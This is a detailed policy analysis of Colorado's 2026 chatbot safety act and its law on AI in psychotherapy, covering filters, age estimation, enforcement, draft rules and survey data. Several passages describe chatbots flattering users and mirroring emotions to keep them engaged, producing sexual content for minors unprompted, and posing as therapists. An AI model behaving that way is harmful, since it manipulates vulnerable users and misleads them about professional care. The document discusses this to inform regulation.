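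Stricter filters also block more harmless replies. If minors receive 50 million harmless replies a year and the better filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, it blocks 500,000 harmless replies to stop 900 explicit ones. Many of the blocked harmless replies would be answers about puberty, health or a novel assigned at school. The act protects access to information about reproductive health, but that protection covers only some of these answers.

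A court would therefore need some way to rule that a filter makes a chatbot too much less useful, even if the court may not consider money. The press release also rules out "operational considerations", but the statute's text offers much less support for that exclusion. A judge could easily decide that a filter which makes each answer take two minutes is not feasible for a chatbot. The most likely reading, then, requires an operator to match the best protection that current technology allows without ruining the service for ordinary users, and gives the operator's budget little or no weight. Under that reading, the 99 percent filter falls short unless the better one blocks too much other content.

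The attorney general can settle part of this question in advance. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed a rule on how it will judge operators' measures. The stated aim is "innovation and flexibility," which will not reassure people who already think the act is too flexible.

### How much depends on the two words?

Roberts's prediction that the bill would do nothing is hard to reconcile with the bill's other requirements. The phrase "technically feasible" limits only one duty, so an operator cannot use it to excuse a missing crisis protocol or a failure to estimate ages.

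The phrase "technically feasible" matters most when a chatbot turns a conversation sexual on its own. Mullica's protocol for stopping sexual conversations has no feasibility limit, and the Miami Herald reported that it would apply even if the chatbot produced such content unprompted. But the official summary of the signed act mentions only a user's prompt. If the summary is right, only the "technically feasible" standard applies when the chatbot starts a sexual conversation itself.

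Critics also say the phrase protects companies from lawsuits. Schott told Wilson that it saves them "from any legal ramifications." The House text has no clause that does this, and it does not stop parents from suing under other laws, as Montoya did before the act existed.

A better version of Schott's point relies on Colorado's product liability statute. Under that statute, a court presumes that a product was not defective if it complied with an applicable state standard, and the injured person has to rebut the presumption. A chatbot company might argue that it met the chatbot act's standard and so deserves that presumption. Whether a chatbot is a "product" is disputed, and so is whether the act's duty would count as this type of standard. But if the argument works, a weak reading of "technically feasible" would help the company against a grieving family as well as against the state. A strong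 reading would help the family, because the same statute presumes that a product was defective if it violated a standard, unless the company rebuts that presumption.

Ball claims that the act is better than nothing, which Montoya denies. Ball is right about its direct effects, since even the weakest reading of the phrase leaves minors with more legal protection than they had in 2025. Montoya worries about its indirect effects, because parents may relax and legislators may consider the subject closed, though Colorado's legislators have not been allowed to do so. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance made the same objection as Montoya to a similar bill in Hawaii, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*.

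### Google's part in the bill

Senator Byron Pelton, a Republican from Sterling, read the Senate a letter from his constituents Lori and Avery Schott. They wrote that big technology companies had in effect written the bill while grieving families stood outside the door. NPR reported in September that Google had played a role in shaping the bill, according to Wilson.

In March, Transformer found that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a new Oregon law but differed from it in similar ways. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could help companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also restricted who could sue and carefully defined when a company counted as knowing that a user was a minor.

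Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer did not report that Google had done the same in Colorado, though it described industry as outspoken in support of the bill there. Neither Google nor the sponsors in the six states answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers.

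Healthier Colorado's communications director, Mary Kate Morr, told Wilson that the process behind the bill included technology companies, mental health providers and teen advocates. She added that the group had pushed for more than Polis signed. The group's summary of the session also lists "industry stakeholders" among those who helped make the bill legally and technologically feasible.

Common wording in six states is good evidence that the bills had a common source. It is weaker evidence of who that source was, and companies routinely comment on bills that affect them. What happened to the three features is more informative, because it shows that if Google wanted the February text, it got only part of it. The House struck out the exemption for chatbots inside other services, and the Senate brought it back without covering social media or companionship features. The test for knowing a user's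 age also changed, while the attorney general still enforces the act.

The sponsors added "technically feasible", the phrase that parents resent most, in April to replace a standard that Blue Rising had attacked. A company may have suggested the phrase, but it was not in the original February bill, which makes it less likely that Google supplied it as part of a template.

Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told Transformer that the provisions on knowing a user's age were a "technical loophole," but he testified in favor of Colorado's bill that same month.

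### The campaign for 2027 and the next governor

On October 13, parents and Blue Rising called on the legislature to strengthen the act in its next session. Schott said the words "technically feasible" had given big technology companies "a get-out-of-jail card" and promised to do everything possible to change them. Montoya asked for a framework that would evolve with the technology. Blue Rising also wants to revive a bill Polis vetoed in 2025, which would have made social media companies take down accounts that sexually exploit minors or sell guns or drugs.

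At the March hearing, Mabrey, one of the bill's sponsors, suggested that a stronger chatbot bill might not get past Polis, a wealthy technology investor, and said he wanted to return to the subject under a governor "less hesitant to take on regulating Big Tech." Alltop of Healthier Colorado also called the bill a starting point that lawmakers might have to revisit, according to The Denver Gazette.

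That governor will be Phil Weiser, the attorney general, who stood beside the parents in October as the Democratic candidate. *Democrat Phil Weiser wins election for governor in Colorado* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he defeated Republican Victor Marx on November 3. He will take over from Polis early in 2027, according to *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx* (Paul, 2026).

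The parents are counting on Weiser's record, which includes work on a $17 billion settlement between Meta and 47 states. At the October event, he spoke in general terms about young people who feel "disconnected and lonely" and said the state had to do something about it, but Wilson quotes nothing from him on "technically feasible" or any particular amendment. The best clues to his position are his department's request in March for changes to the bill and its later decision to explain the phrase by rule.

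Weiser's election removes the veto that Mabrey feared from Polis, but it doesn't supply the votes to change the phrase, which the Senate refused to do as recently as May. The easiest amendment to pass would probably be a short one that requires "all technically feasible measures, regardless of cost." Healthier Colorado would have little reason to object, since it says the act already means this. Blue Rising would get a clearer law, but the amendment wouldn't answer Montoya's question of why a company may offer children a chatbot that it cannot make safe.

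## How will the chatbot act be enforced, and what do the attorney general's rules add?

The attorney general enforces the chatbot act by suing operators for civil penalties. A parent whose child comes to harm probably cannot sue under the act itself.

Consumers may be unable to sue under the chatbot act, which belongs to part 17 of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. When the legislature created part 17 in 2024, it gave the attorney general exclusive power to enforce it and ruled out private suits. Legislators rewrote the part in May 2026, so those limits may have changed, but Transformer's finding in March that the chatbot bill restricted who could sue suggests that they remain. The Consumer Protection Act ordinarily lets a consumer sue over a deceptive trade practice for actual damages or $500, whichever is greater, and for triple damages if the company acted in bad faith.

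A family can still sue over negligence or a defective product, as Juliana Peralta's parents did, but enforcement of the act's duties depends on the budget and priorities of one state office.

### How large could a penalty be?

The maximum penalty rose from $1,000 per violation in the introduced bill to $5,000 in the House version, which also counted each unlawful output separately. Healthier Colorado says the final law carries the Consumer Protection Act's general maximum of $20,000, so the Senate must have raised it again.

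The Colorado Department of Law's August 11 draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* indirectly supports that figure. The draft states no penalty, but it describes the chatbot act's sections as provisions of the Consumer Protection Act. This is decent evidence but not proof, because a section can carry its own lower penalty, as the House version did.

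How a court counts violations matters as much as the maximum penalty. Under the Consumer Protection Act, each consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation. For example, an operator with inadequate safeguards might have a chatbot that sends ten explicit replies to each of 200 minors, or one that sends 600 to a single minor over several months.

| Version | One violation is | 200 minors, 10 replies each | One minor, 600 replies |
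|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill, $1,000 | Each minor | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Introduced bill, $1,000 | Each reply | $2 million | $600,000 |
| House version, $5,000 | Each reply | $10 million | $3 million |
| Final law, $20,000 | Each minor | $4 million | $20,000 |
| Final law, $20,000 | Each reply, as a "transaction" | $40 million | $12 million |

If a court counts violations by consumer, the final law is weaker than the House version whenever the average minor receives more than four unlawful replies. This is likely with companion apps, whose heaviest users exchange thousands of messages with them. The attorney general would want to count each exchange as a transaction, but that word normally suggests a purchase or some other deal, which a free chat message is not.

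These figures are maximums, and a judge could set much lower penalties. The act requires operators to take measures against explicit replies, so such a reply does not by itself break the law. The state would have to prove that the measures were inadequate, and a company could then argue that one bad filter counts as only one violation.

### Rules that the act did not require

The legislature required the attorney general to write rules for the ADMT Act but let him decide whether to write them for the chatbot act, as Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) explains. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says rules would clarify companies' obligations, especially what the annual report must contain.

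The Colorado Attorney General's office took informal comments from June 15 to July 13, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). It filed the draft rules on August 11 and asked anyone who wanted to influence the next version to comment by September 4. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* gave September 23 as the expected date for that version. The new version came out on October 6, less than three weeks before the public hearing on October 26.

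As of early December, there was no public report that the office had adopted final rules. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compared California's "finalized regulations" on automated decisions with the text of Colorado's statute. The draft rules would take effect on January 1, 2027. Under Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act, a new rule can take effect no sooner than 20 days after it is published in its final form, so the office would have to publish by about December 12 to meet that date.

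The provisions below are from the August draft, and some may have changed in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, says the October version has "a number of constructive revisions" but that several provisions still go beyond the statutes.

### Narrow topics, dating games and companions

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data practices, was among the groups that wrote to the attorney general in July. It asked him to clarify the act's key terms and exclusions, including the exclusion for chatbots limited to a "narrow and discrete topic."

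Under the August draft, the department would consider whether a chatbot's output comes from completing "a bounded task," such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. This would help a dentist's booking bot but do little for the gardening bot, because a conversation about roses has no obvious end. Menu-based and rule-based bots would also count as narrow if they cannot produce sexual content or discuss suicide. Bots with a fixed set of replies can easily meet that condition, but they were already the least likely to need help.

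The draft gives more useful guidance on dating games, whose developers might claim the exclusion for video games. The department would consider whether the chatbot is "the primary or only component" of the game. A product consisting of an AI boyfriend and a score counter would probably not qualify for the exclusion.

Two other exclusions, for educational tools and for features inside other software, are unavailable to products designed to simulate emotional companionship. The draft lists signs of such a design:

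- users can give the chatbot a name, gender, avatar or fictional backstory;
- it remembers users' preferences and past conversations;
- its developer promoted, or failed to address, flattery and constant agreement.

Many general assistants have a memory, and some let users choose a personality. An assistant in an email program could therefore show several of these signs even if its users only ask it to schedule meetings. The department would weigh all the circumstances, so no single sign is decisive, but a company could not be sure in advance what the department would conclude.

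### Age estimation

The August draft sets nine conditions for any method of estimating age. Among other things, the operator would have to test the method's accuracy, look for fraud, limit the data it collects and keep that data no longer than necessary.

The accuracy condition is weaker than it sounds because it requires only rates "in line with industry standard rates." If the software everyone uses mistakes a third of 17-year-olds for adults, an operator whose software does the same meets the condition. The standard would become stricter only as the available products improved.

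Operators would also have to use age signals that operating systems and app stores send them under other laws. This condition appears to respond to FPF (2026), which had asked for rules that work with Colorado's new Digital Age Assurance Act. Operators could not willfully disregard evidence that contradicts a signal, such as a user who keeps writing about eighth grade on a phone that reports its owner is 30.

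The draft's most intrusive requirement is that an operator would have to reassess its age estimates in light of new information, including what users reveal in conversation and how they behave. Software can do this without any employee reading the messages, but it has to analyze adults' conversations to find the minors. That is in tension with the condition that operators collect only the data necessary for age estimation. NetChoice (2026) had asked for practical methods that "safeguard consumer privacy and free expression," and its members will presumably say that continuous analysis safeguards neither.

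The alternative, a single age check at sign-up, is also unattractive because a 15-year-old who got past it would go without a minor's protections for as long as she kept the account.

The draft makes some allowance for small firms by having the department consider an operator's size and financial resources, as well as the cost and effectiveness of available techniques, when judging whether a method is commercially reasonable. The department would also consider design tricks, such as a sign-up form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date, when deciding whether an operator had ignored evidence that a user was a minor.

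### Disclaimers and characters called "doctor"

The August draft sets design requirements for the duty to disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that a chatbot is AI. A permanent on-screen disclaimer would have to stay visible without scrolling or clicking, appear in the language of the conversation, and be at least as large as the largest other text on the interface. On a phone, a disclaimer as large as the app's main heading could fill a noticeable part of the screen.

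The size rule applies only to permanent disclaimers. An operator that instead shows a notice at the start and every three hours would have to follow the draft's general rules on plain language, accessibility and readability, which set no minimum size. The draft therefore gives companies a reason to choose periodic notices, even though they can interrupt an emotional conversation, unlike a permanent disclaimer. The department could fix this by requiring permanent disclaimers to be easy to read, without tying their size to the rest of the screen.

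For products without a screen, the disclaimer would have to be louder than the conversation. The department would also consider whether the operator had tested what users understand and whether the disclosure "supports safer decision-making." Few other parts of the draft encourage companies to find out whether their disclosures work.

The draft rules would apply the ban on posing as a licensed professional to characters that users make themselves. The department would consider whether an operator had controls against profile names such as "therapist," "psychologist" or "doctor" where a reasonable user would take them to mean professional services. Companion apps often let users create and share characters, so this could affect many profiles. An operator might object that the act prohibits only its own statements, made knowingly or recklessly, but that defense gets weaker once the operator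 knows that thousands of people are talking to a character named after a profession.

### What the department means by "technically feasible"

The attorney general's draft gave the parents who fought over the words "technically feasible" more than the Senate had. The department would consider whether other companies already use comparable safeguards and whether commercially available technology could substantially reduce the risk. If a company's preferred safeguard is unavailable, the department would consider alternatives, including substantial changes to the chatbot or "choosing not to deploy" it.

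That last alternative is close to Cynthia Montoya's demand that companies keep unsafe products off the shelves. It is only one of several listed factors, so it does not create a duty to withdraw a chatbot that sometimes produces sexual content. But it weakens the defense that a company did everything its system allowed, because a company can always choose not to offer the system to minors.

The list omits cost and company size, although the draft's test for age estimation includes both. This supports Healthier Colorado's view that expense is no excuse, but only weakly, because the list is open-ended and the draft's factors for "reasonable measures" against emotional dependence also omit cost.

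Under the draft, an operator would also be in a stronger position if it could document that it had tested its safeguards, found their limits, considered alternatives and established that further measures were not feasible. Senator Roberts feared that companies would write their own rules. Under this approach they would at least have to write down their reasons, which the attorney general could compare with what competitors had achieved.

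The operator whose filter blocks 99 percent of explicit replies would struggle to defend its choice if its rivals had already installed the filter that blocks 99.9 percent, but it would have a much better case if that filter existed only in a research laboratory.

NetChoice had asked for both "flexible compliance standards" and "objective chatbot safety criteria." Having both is difficult, and the department chose flexibility. Companies can use its list of factors to decide what evidence to collect, but it doesn't set how many failures are too many. The factors describe how the department would judge a company, but a court could read the statute differently.

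### Crisis protocols and the annual report

FPF also asked for rules on creating and carrying out the protocols for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The August draft has no separate rule on this and lets operators decide the escalation procedure, but it requires them to describe their protocols to the state in detail.

The draft also defines the "evidence-based methods" that the act requires. Researchers must have validated the method, including its sensitivity (the share of people at risk it identifies) and specificity (the share of people not at risk it correctly rules out). The draft's examples include the Columbia scale and the ninth question of a standard depression questionnaire, which asks how often the patient has had thoughts of death or self-harm.

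These are questionnaires for a person to answer. Their accuracy may not carry over to software that scans ordinary conversation for signs of danger, so the operator would have to validate that software separately or have the chatbot ask the questions. ZwillGen, a law firm, says that Colorado requires evidence-based methods for *detecting* suicidal ideation, whereas the draft describes them as methods for *measuring* it. On the firm's reading, both the figures in the report and the software that decides when to show a hotline number would need validation.

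The report itself would grow far beyond the act's four items:

| Subject | What the act requires | What the August draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals | The number of referrals in a year | The total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that responded to real signs of risk |
| Response to users at risk | Any protocols | Details such as the thresholds for human review, when the operator calls the police, and how it recognizes figurative language |
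| Harmful replies about suicide | Any protocols | The filters and training used, and how the operator handles attempts to get around them |
| Testing | Further metrics that the attorney general considers necessary | How the operator finds failures, with its reliability figures over time |
| Age | Nothing specific | Users by age group, and the number first taken for adults and later found to be minors, or the reverse |
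| Sexual content shown to minors | Nothing specific | Outside reports and the operator's own detections in four categories, with the time taken to resolve reports |

The referral count is easier to interpret alongside the total number of conversations. If an operator's referrals rise from 4,000 to 6,000 while its conversations rise from one million to three million, its referral rate has fallen from four per thousand conversations to two.

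The accuracy figure measures how many referrals were justified, but not how many people in danger received one. Suppose 10,000 conversations in a year involve a real risk of suicide, and an operator makes 1,000 referrals, of which 950 are justified. Its reported accuracy is 95 percent, though it missed 9,050 of the conversations. An operator could raise this figure by responding only to the most explicit statements, which would defeat the act's purpose. The draft requires operators to explain how they find missed cases, but it does not prescribe a common measure, so the public could not easily compare companies. It also does not require operators to report how many users followed a referral.

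The figures on sexual content have a similar problem, because an operator that searches hard for failures will report more of them than one that barely looks. The number of outside reports is a partial check, since an operator with many of them and almost no detections of its own would stand out.

Companies may challenge the department's authority to ask for some of this. The act allows additional metrics that are "necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of safeguards and protocols. A breakdown of all users by age doesn't clearly meet that standard, although the attorney general can answer that most of the safeguards work only if the age estimates are accurate. The breakdown also needs correcting, because its last two groups are people under 25 and people over 25, and neither clearly includes a user who is exactly 25.

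The draft sorts operators into five tiers, from fewer than 500,000 monthly users to more than 10 million, but would require the same annual report from all of them, whether a start-up with 3,000 users or OpenAI. An operator could submit a similar report prepared for another state, with an appendix covering Colorado's additional requirements. The department could ask any operator for records or a demonstration to verify its report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. Seyfarth says the rules create "more operational work than the statutes suggest", which is true of the annual report.

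### More time or stronger rules

Consumer groups want the attorney general to go further. In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy research center, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for rules to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text." The three groups filed more comments on October 26, and EPIC reports that its counsel Kara Williams testified at a hearing that day. She said draft rules on automated decisions would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

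The attorney general's rules can close only some loopholes. He may interpret "technically feasible" strictly, but he cannot extend the act to a customer service bot that the legislature expressly excluded, and a rule that did so would probably be challenged in court.

Business groups mainly want more time. At the hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short compliance period and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants obligations to begin at least twelve months after the final rules come out. Failing that, Crenshaw asks for a grace period or staged dates. The Chamber also wants the department to publish an estimate of the rules' cost to businesses.

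A twelve-month delay of the rules would help chatbot operators only in part. The act would still apply from January 1, 2027, because the legislature set that date and the attorney general cannot change it by rule. Operators would have to follow the act's undefined phrases that year without the rules that explain them. But they would have more time to meet requirements found only in the rules, such as large disclaimers and most of the annual report.

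The attorney general's office did not offer a delay, but it said in the cover letter to the October draft that the attorney general would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies come into compliance. The Chamber replied that such a statement "does not bind future enforcement decisions" and does not define those violations or give examples. It wants the department either to extend the deadline or to write the policy into the rules, with notice and a chance to correct a violation.

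The Chamber is right that the statement is not binding, and the election has strengthened its objection. Once Weiser becomes governor, his successor as attorney general will make nearly all the decisions the letter describes, and could drop the policy without changing any rules.

If the successor keeps it, the word "and" will matter because egregious conduct may not be enough without intent. A company that launches a companion app for teenagers with no crisis protocol would be an obvious first target. A company that installs a cheap filter, tests it badly and lets hundreds of explicit replies through may have acted egregiously, but it could say it never intended the result. Most of the failures parents described to legislators were unintended, or at least the companies would say they were.

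## How may AI be used in psychotherapy?

Colorado's therapists have had to follow the therapy act since August 12, 2026, while chatbot operators have until January 2027 to prepare. The act has two sets of rules. The first, which state licensing boards enforce, limits what therapists may let an AI system do with their clients. The second, which is part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, limits what anyone, usually a company, may claim about an AI system. A chatbot breaks neither set of rules if no therapist uses it and its maker never presents it as therapy, even if people regularly tell it about their depression.

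### What a therapist may hand over to AI

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, as signed, covers psychologists, social workers, counselors and everyone else allowed to provide psychotherapy under Colorado law. They may use AI for "administrative support," such as scheduling, billing and routine messages that contain no therapeutic advice. They may also use it for "supplementary support," which includes writing therapy notes, tracking a client's progress, finding referrals, and collecting mood ratings, intake questionnaires or sleep logs. The therapist remains responsible for reviewing the system's output.

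The rules are much stricter when AI communicates with the client. An AI system may engage in "therapeutic communication" only while the therapist, the client and the system are interacting in real time. The act defines therapeutic communication as interaction in a clinical or professional setting that amounts to psychotherapy. Examples include reflecting a client's emotions, suggesting strategies and reassuring someone in distress.

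A therapist could have a client rehearse a difficult conversation with an AI version of his father during a session, as long as she takes part. She could not leave him alone with the program and read the transcript that evening, because the act's definition of "synchronous" expressly excludes later review.

The rule is looser for treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations, which AI may draft without the therapist present as long as the therapist reviews and approves them. The act sets no standard for that review. A therapist who spends ten seconds reviewing each plan before approving it arguably complies with the wording, though a licensing board might disagree.

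Suppose a client emails his therapist about a bad week, an AI system drafts a reply with coping advice, and the therapist corrects the draft and sends it. The reply is lawful if the draft counts as a recommendation, because she approved it, but unlawful if the AI system is communicating with the client, because nobody was interacting in real time. The first reading is better, since the client receives only what the therapist has adopted as her own message. But the act's definition of administrative support mentions drafting only for messages without therapeutic advice, so a cautious therapist might write the reply herself.

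Therapists, including those who have never used AI, must also give each new client written information about the limits on AI in psychotherapy.

### Consent to recording

Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, a therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things is not enough. The client can refuse or withdraw consent later, and the therapist may not refuse to treat the client for that reason.

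One agreement covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use materially changes. If the software company began using recordings to train its models, for instance, the therapist would probably need a new agreement. The act does not explain what happens in group therapy when one member refuses, but the safest reading is that the therapist may not record the session.

The consent rule applies only to recording and transcription. A therapist who types her recollections into an AI system after the session to produce a note does not need consent under this rule, though privacy law still restricts where she can send a client's information. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law* says that providers must disclose any use of AI for supplementary support, which is broader than what the act requires.

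### What a company may claim

Nobody may use "any term, letter, or phrase" in an AI system's advertising, interface or output to convey any of three things:

- that a licensed professional provides or endorses the output, or that it is equivalent to a professional's services;
- that the system provides psychotherapy;
- that a user's data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality.

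The rule on professional status covers what a company implies as well as what it states. Unlike the similar ban in the House text of the chatbot act, it has no "knowingly or recklessly" condition. A company whose chatbot character only suggests a therapist, for example through a soothing manner, a couch and a notepad, therefore faces more legal risk under the therapy act than under the chatbot act.

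These rules govern wording and do not forbid a company from offering the service itself, although earlier versions of the bill did. The introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* barred anyone from providing psychotherapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a regulated professional conducted it. The House version of April 16, 2026, kept that clause and added that an AI system "must not provide" psychotherapy without a professional taking part. The Senate version of May 8 contains neither clause.

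| Subject | Introduced bill | House version | Signed act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in therapeutic communication with clients | Banned | Allowed if the therapist takes part in real time | Same, and later review does not count |
| AI that detects emotions or mental states | Banned for therapists | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Written notice to new clients | Not required | Not required | Required |
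| Offering AI psychotherapy without a professional | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone | No general ban |
| Telling users that their data is confidential | Banned | Banned | Banned if it suggests therapist-client confidentiality |

Several descriptions of the act do not reflect the change. The Colorado General Assembly's final fiscal note still lists a ban on providing psychotherapy without a license. Representative Rydin, one of the sponsors, said in August that the law requires a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy, according to DHInsights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026). The Center Square's *Colorado Senate OKs limits on AI in healthcare, youth issues* called the bill a "near-total ban of AI in therapy." This description is roughly right for unsupervised AI in a therapist's practice but wrong for AI products that people use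 on their own.

Colorado's older licensing law might still apply to a company that provides psychotherapy through software, but a prosecutor would have a hard time showing that a chatbot subscription meets the law's definition of psychotherapy. The law defines it as treatment or counseling "in a professional relationship," and the legislature has asked courts to read that definition in its "narrowest sense."

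### Fines and complaints

A licensing board can fine a therapist up to $5,000 per violation, according to the fiscal note. A company that makes a forbidden claim faces a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, the usual maximum under the Consumer Protection Act. The rules for companies are in the same part of the Consumer Protection Act as the chatbot act, so it is equally doubtful that a misled user can sue under them.

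Psychiatrists presumably have to follow the rules for therapists, since the law permits them to provide psychotherapy. But the act adds a ground for discipline only against people licensed, registered or certified under the state's mental health statute, and psychiatrists hold medical licenses. To discipline a psychiatrist who broke the rules, the state medical board would have to rely on its own powers.

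Legislative staff expected few cases and gave the agencies no extra money. The licensing boards will mostly respond to complaints, so they may miss violations that clients don't object to. For example, a client who discovers that his therapist recorded him without asking has good reason to complain, but he has little reason to report a chatbot he likes, even if his therapist set it up unlawfully.

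### The exceptions

Accredited or approved training programs can use AI, so a counseling student may practice on a simulated patient. A professional must review or control any exercise that involves clinical decisions, and nobody may market the system for use with real clients. Researchers can test AI therapy on people under the oversight of a federally registered ethics board, as long as they do not offer it to consumers or use it for psychotherapy outside the study.

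The exception for self-help tools is much wider. It lists coaching, journaling, meditation, mood monitoring, "therapeutic homework," safety planning and other wellness tools. A tool qualifies if it does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly discloses that it is not a substitute for clinical care. Therapists may use or recommend such tools, and the rules on companies' claims do not apply to them.

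That last part may go further than legislators meant. Read literally, it would let a journaling app with the right disclaimer promise the same confidentiality as a therapist without breaking this section. The attorney general would have to rely on the general ban on deceptive practices instead.

The act does not define "treat," though what it allows depends heavily on that word. A breathing exercise that a tired office worker uses as a wellness tool is part of a treatment when a therapist assigns it to a client with panic disorder. The phrase "therapeutic homework" suggests that legislators wanted to allow such assignments, but this homework is useful only if it helps with the client's disorder.

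The exception for products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem. It covers technology that the agency has authorized, approved or cleared for delivering behavioral health interventions, or against which it has chosen not to enforce its rules under its "enforcement discretion." But the product must also not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so an AI program that the FDA cleared as a treatment for depression would not qualify. The exception therefore helps low-risk products, most of which could already rely on the self-help exception. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary says that the products must not diagnose or treat these disorders, but otherwise describes them only as regulated by the FDA.

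### Four products

A therapist who uses software to record her sessions and draft her notes is using AI for supplementary support. She needs written consent before the first recording and must review the notes. If the software also suggests trying exposure exercises next week, that is a therapeutic recommendation, which she must approve before acting on it. The software is also allowed to flag that a client sounded anxious, which the introduced bill would have prohibited.

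Suppose a therapist treats a woman for panic disorder and recommends a chatbot for use between sessions. If the chatbot logs her moods, reminds her of her homework and carries the disclaimer, the therapist can probably rely on the self-help exception. If it talks her through panic attacks with techniques meant to reduce her disorder, it is treating her without the therapist present. The therapist could argue that a client's bedroom is not "a clinical or professional setting," but that defense would be risky because the act separately bars therapists from using AI to provide a "clinical intervention" without meeting its conditions.

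If the woman finds the same chatbot herself, nobody breaks the act. Her therapist's involvement makes its use unlawful, even though a therapist who knows about the chatbot could notice if it gave bad advice.

The law is less clear when a clinic runs the chatbot, because the rules for professionals bind individuals, not companies. The clinic's therapists must not "allow" AI to communicate with clients on its own, but a salaried therapist may have no say in what her employer installs.

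An app with guided meditations and sleep stories qualifies as self-help if it carries the disclaimer. Leaving out the disclaimer isn't a violation in itself, because an app that makes none of the three forbidden claims doesn't need the self-help exception. The company needs it only if its marketing begins to resemble a therapist's.

A company that calls its app an "AI therapist" represents that the app provides psychotherapy, which is a deceptive trade practice. A disclaimer in small print would not exempt the company, because the exception applies only to apps that do not treat disorders. The company would probably comply with the therapy act if it renamed the app "AI wellness companion" and removed every reference to therapy from the screen and the chatbot's replies, even if it left the underlying model unchanged. Under the House version, the renamed app would still have been unlawful if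 it provided psychotherapy.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT is in the same position as the renamed app. It can discuss depression, explain cognitive behavioral therapy (a common treatment in which people learn to question distressing thoughts) and suggest exercises. Its maker does not violate the act as long as the output does not claim to be therapy. But users may ask a chatbot to play their therapist, and the act has no exception for role-play. A reply that begins "as your therapist" might therefore count against the company, though the company could argue that the user knowingly asked for fiction.

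### One in eight young people

Representative Mabrey told colleagues that one in eight "patients" aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, The Gazette reported. The figure comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). Its survey of 1,058 people in February and March 2025 found that 13.1 percent had done so, which represents about 5.4 million people.

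The respondents were young people in general, not patients. They were asked whether they had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous, so someone who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count. The rate was higher among those aged 18 to 21, at 22.2 percent, but only 147 respondents were in that age group.

The figure was out of date by the time Mabrey used it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025 and found that 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for such advice. They published this finding in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) on June 1, two days before Governor Polis signed the bill. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the change as a rise of more than 40 percent in a year, but the two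 surveys were about nine months apart.

Some of the growth could be due to changes in the later survey, which added "stressed" to the list of feelings and named more chatbots as examples. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5 to 42.8 percent, which works out to 8.6 percent of all young people in the first survey and 8.2 percent in the second. The whole increase therefore came from people who sought advice less than once a month.

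About 63 percent of chatbot users in the later survey had told nobody about their use. Respondents who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use chatbots, at 27.7 percent. Many users are therefore also in contact with the health system. McBain and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients about chatbot use. A good time to ask would be when therapists give new clients Colorado's written notice, but the act requires them only to describe the limits on AI in psychotherapy.

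Mabrey's figure is good evidence that young people want this kind of help from chatbots. It supports his bill less well, because the surveys gave general products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI as examples. The act does not cover such products unless they are presented as therapy.

### The case for human therapists

Rydin, a practicing therapist, told KUNC that the bill's main purpose was "making sure that therapy stays between humans" (*As generative AI alters Colorado’s medical system, state lawmakers propose some guardrails*, 2026). She argued in the House that the state regulates her profession for a reason and that a chatbot can never replicate the relationship between therapist and client.

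Senator Mullica gave a more practical reason. According to Colorado Newsline, he said therapy comes from a professional with expertise and with "the ability to hold that individual accountable." If a therapist gives dangerous advice, a client can complain to a board that can end her career, but no board can do that to a chatbot. This is a strong reason to keep therapists responsible for the AI they use. It does not by itself explain why a therapist must be present in real time, since a board could also punish her for choosing a bad chatbot or failing to check on it.

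Mabrey objected that companies design chatbots to please people and keep them engaged, and that the chatbots "mirror emotional tone rather than challenge it." Challenge matters in therapy because sympathy alone may strengthen a belief that needs questioning, such as a socially anxious person's certainty that everyone at work despises him. About 92 percent of young users in the later survey called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect flattery more than quality.

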